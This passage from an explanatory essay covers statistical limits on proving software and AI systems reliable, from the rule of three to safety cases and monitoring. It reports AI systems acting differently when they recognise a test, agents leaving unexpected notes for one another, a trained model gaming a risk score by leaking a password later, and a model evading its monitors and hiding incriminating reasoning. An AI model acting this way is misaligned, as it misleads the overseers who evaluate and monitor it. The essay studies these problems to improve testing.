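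Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief with evidence. Someone with no useful prior belief who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and would need to watch it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of a billion more.

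Further testing improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures appear first, leaving the rare ones. In one command-and-control system, increasing testing about twelvefold made the average time between failures less than four times as long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A fault that rare hardly matters on one computer, but across 5,000 computers it causes about one error a year.

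Some safety rules reflect these limits. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

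### Test cases that differ from real use

The rule of three holds only if the test cases come from the operational profile, the mix of situations that a system meets in use and how often each occurs. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers pay partly by gift card, but only 10 of the 10,000 test requests involve one. If all ten pass, the shop still can't rule out a failure rate of 26% on such requests. At 40 gift-card requests a day, that would mean about ten wrong payments a day. If the shop tested 300 more gift-card requests and they all passed, the upper limit would fall to about 0.4 wrong payments a day.

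The profile also changes after release, as customers find new uses and fraudsters learn. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knows how to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. The driving calculation has the same weakness. In a discussion that Derek Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends the RAND argument but notes that it depends on the car and its patterns of use staying the same. The car never stays exactly the same if the company updates its software every month.

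Test cases must also be independent. If a program generated the 10,000 requests from 50 templates, and success depends only on the template, the test contains 50 independent cases and the upper limit on the failure rate is 6% instead of 0.03%.

Testing a language model only once on each request can miss rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the models gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. These figures depend on a very accurate judge. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer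 for about 63% of requests. Olmo-3-7B's figure was 18%, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its answers.

Angell and colleagues also found a more efficient way to measure such small probabilities. They alter a model's internal calculations to make it less safe, sample harmful answers from the altered version, and weight each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the real one, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. A shop that rents its language model can't use it, because the shop has no access to the model's internal calculations.

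If the test oracle (the check that decides whether an output is correct) detects only a share d of failures, then after n test requests with no reported failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/(nd). With d = 20%, the limit after 10,000 requests rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, which is 1,500 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests a day.

### Models that recognise a test

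A language model may recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations. The model had often said that it was in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2025).

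Counting how often a model says it is being tested only partly measures how often it recognises a test. The news site Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or just mentioned them less often. GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning, so Transformer suggests that it may recognise tests even more often than it mentions them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 likewise describes awareness of being tested as significant and not always put into words.

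*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The classifiers scored above 0.7 for every model, where guessing would score 0.5. The internal activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but that information may not affect what a model does.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested could increase its covert actions. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, reports that suppressing test recognition in Claude Mythos Preview made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that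 found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models, and another in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. These findings don't justify dismissing every good safety result as a response to being tested, but the size of the effect has to be measured for each model and each kind of behaviour.

A developer can compare how often a model mentions tests during evaluations and in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in both settings for the model Beam, except in tests that tried to break its safety rules. The report cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

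Suppose a model recognises 80% of the test cases as tests and always behaves well in those. Only 2,000 of 10,000 clean runs are then informative, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate instead of 0.03%. The tester rarely knows what share of the cases the model recognises.

### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen

All the calculations so far concern failures the team knew to look for. OpenAI had no test for agents leaving notes for one another, because nobody there had expected them to do it. A team can still estimate how often failures it hasn't thought of will occur.

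Suppose staff read 2,000 of the refund assistant's conversations and write down everything that went wrong, without a fixed list of categories. They find several common types of failure and six types that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of types seen once divided by the number of conversations:

6 / 2,000 = 0.3%

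About 0.3% of further conversations should show a type of failure that staff have not seen before. This estimate comes from treating each of the 2,000 conversations in turn as if it arrived after the other 1,999. Six of them show a type of failure that appears in none of the others and so would have been new.

At 2,000 requests a day, the shop should at first expect about six such conversations a day. Fixing the common failures would not change this number, but reading more conversations should lower it. If staff read another 2,000 and only four failure types appear exactly once in all 4,000, the estimate falls to 0.1%.

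The estimate is rough, with a standard error of at least 0.12 percentage points for six single types. It also depends on how finely staff divide failures into types. If they file all six under "wrong reply", the estimate drops to zero even though the assistant hasn't changed. Even if the types are well chosen, an estimate of zero doesn't mean that no types remain. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and a new type could be a misspelled name or a payment to a stranger. Like the rule of three, the estimate applies only while conversations come from the same operational profile.

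### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers sometimes fear a specific behaviour that they have never seen in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such behaviour by measuring the probability that the model produces the forbidden output for each test request. When the output is a specific piece of text, they can calculate this probability directly from the model, even if it is one in a million.

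They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other extremes, suggests that these scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives the probability to expect from the riskiest request in a much larger set. This invented example starts from 1,000 test requests:

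| Number of requests | Chance of the forbidden output from the riskiest one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test that recorded only whether the output occurred would almost certainly have found nothing in the first 1,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests asking Claude models how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but not to promise users a particular failure rate. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and the test requests came from the same source as the later ones.

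Later tests were less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They attribute part of the problem to rare kinds of input. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the set contains no attacks, the line fitted to it describes only ordinary prompts, and a better fitting method would not help if ordinary prompts carry no information about the attacks.

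Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent avoiding traps on a grid. A model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the most capable models.

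### Waymo's safety record and its freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has far more operating experience than most developers of AI systems. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* Injury crashes are common enough that their rate can be measured well over this many miles. The distance is also close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if nobody dies and the system doesn't change during those miles.

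On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the same cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The order covers deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it remains in force until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. It also stopped freeway rides in its other cities.

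An average over all miles can hide a serious fault in a rare situation. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, notes that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only 5 of its 13 operating areas. Suppose 10 million of the miles were on freeways, and the cars met a closure once every 100,000 miles. If they drove into 5% of the closures, the record would contain five such cases. Even if all five endangered road workers, the injury rate would not change unless a car hit somebody.

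Construction zones are foreseeable, and Potter adds that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California. Injury counts were therefore the wrong measure for this fault. A team can learn much sooner from violations of the invariant "the car never enters a closed road" than from injuries, because most violations hurt nobody.

### Prior evidence

A common reply to the infeasibility arguments is that testers always know something about a system before they test it. The refund assistant may share its payment code with an earlier version that handled 90,000 requests without a wrong payment. If the team counts each of those requests as a fifth of a new test request, they add the equivalent of 18,000 clean runs to the 10,000 new ones and lower the limit from 0.03% to about 0.011%.

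This is reasonable for code that hasn't changed, but the "fifth" is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and a retrained classifier may differ from the old one in ways that nobody can list. A company's good record with past products doesn't help much either. If its last ten products all met their reliability target, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%.

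When the target is very strict, almost all the evidence also has to come from before the test. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million after 10,000 clean runs, the team would need prior evidence equivalent to another 2,990,000 clean runs, so the new test would hardly affect the conclusion.

### Layers that fail together

Another reply is to combine several imperfect safeguards. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, only 1 in 10,000 attacks gets past both. In Butler and Finelli's example, three programs vote on each result. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, a system that does one calculation a second has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

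Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that using different versions increases reliability to some extent.

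One reason two filters miss the same attacks is that some attacks are hard for both. Suppose 98% of attacks are easy and both filters catch them all, while each filter misses half of the other 2%. Each filter then misses 1% of attacks overall. If their misses among the hard attacks are independent, both miss a quarter of those, which is 1 attack in 200. That is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying the two overall miss rates. Attackers make this worse by choosing the hard attacks.

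Language models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. The four judges, for example, all preferred the same wrong customer-service agent. It is better to combine different kinds of safeguards. A daily cap on payments applies whatever the customer writes, and it limits the loss even when every other layer fails. The team should also test the layers together, because separate results for each filter don't show how often an attack gets through both. To show that fewer than 1 attack in 10,000 does, the team needs to run about 30,000 attacks on the combined system, all of which must fail.

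### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The shop might claim that it has a 0.1% chance of losing more than €10,000 in a month to wrong payments. It would support this claim with the daily cap, tests of the cap through every channel, and the nightly comparison of payments with orders. It would also list its assumptions, for example that no other program can call the payment service.

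Writing the assumptions down lets other people challenge them and lets the team include in its estimate the chance that they are false. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious estimate in which the system fails whenever an assumption is false. If the team is 98% sure that its assumptions hold, the chance of the large loss rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. More tests of the cap would barely lower that figure, so the team's time is better spent checking who can call the payment service.

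In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's view that Claude Fable 5 posed a very low alignment risk. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was right to revise the rating, and the change suggests that the earlier one did not allow enough for unexpected kinds of failure.

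### Monitoring after release

Live monitoring avoids some of these problems because it covers the real operational profile. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts with live requests, so that a developer could see when a model is getting close to a forbidden behaviour. But monitors can miss failures too. OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. The company also found that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This doesn't show that the model tends to evade monitors unprompted, but because it can, an absence of alerts is weaker evidence than it used to be.

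Monitoring for rare failures also produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, and ten of them fail seriously. A monitor that catches eight of those failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests produces about 1,008 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are real. Staff who read only the first hundred alerts would probably find one real failure or none.

Monitoring works best when a failure is quick to detect and possible to reverse. A shop can often recover a double payment that it finds the next morning, but a hospital can't reverse a fatal dose.

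The speed of a release matters for the same reason. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, someone with no prior belief about a system who has seen it handle 4,000 requests without a failure should expect a 50% chance of a first failure in the next 4,000, and a 99% chance in the next 400,000. The refund team has some prior knowledge of its system, so its risk is lower, but it should still have the payment cap and the nightly check running before it expands the release.
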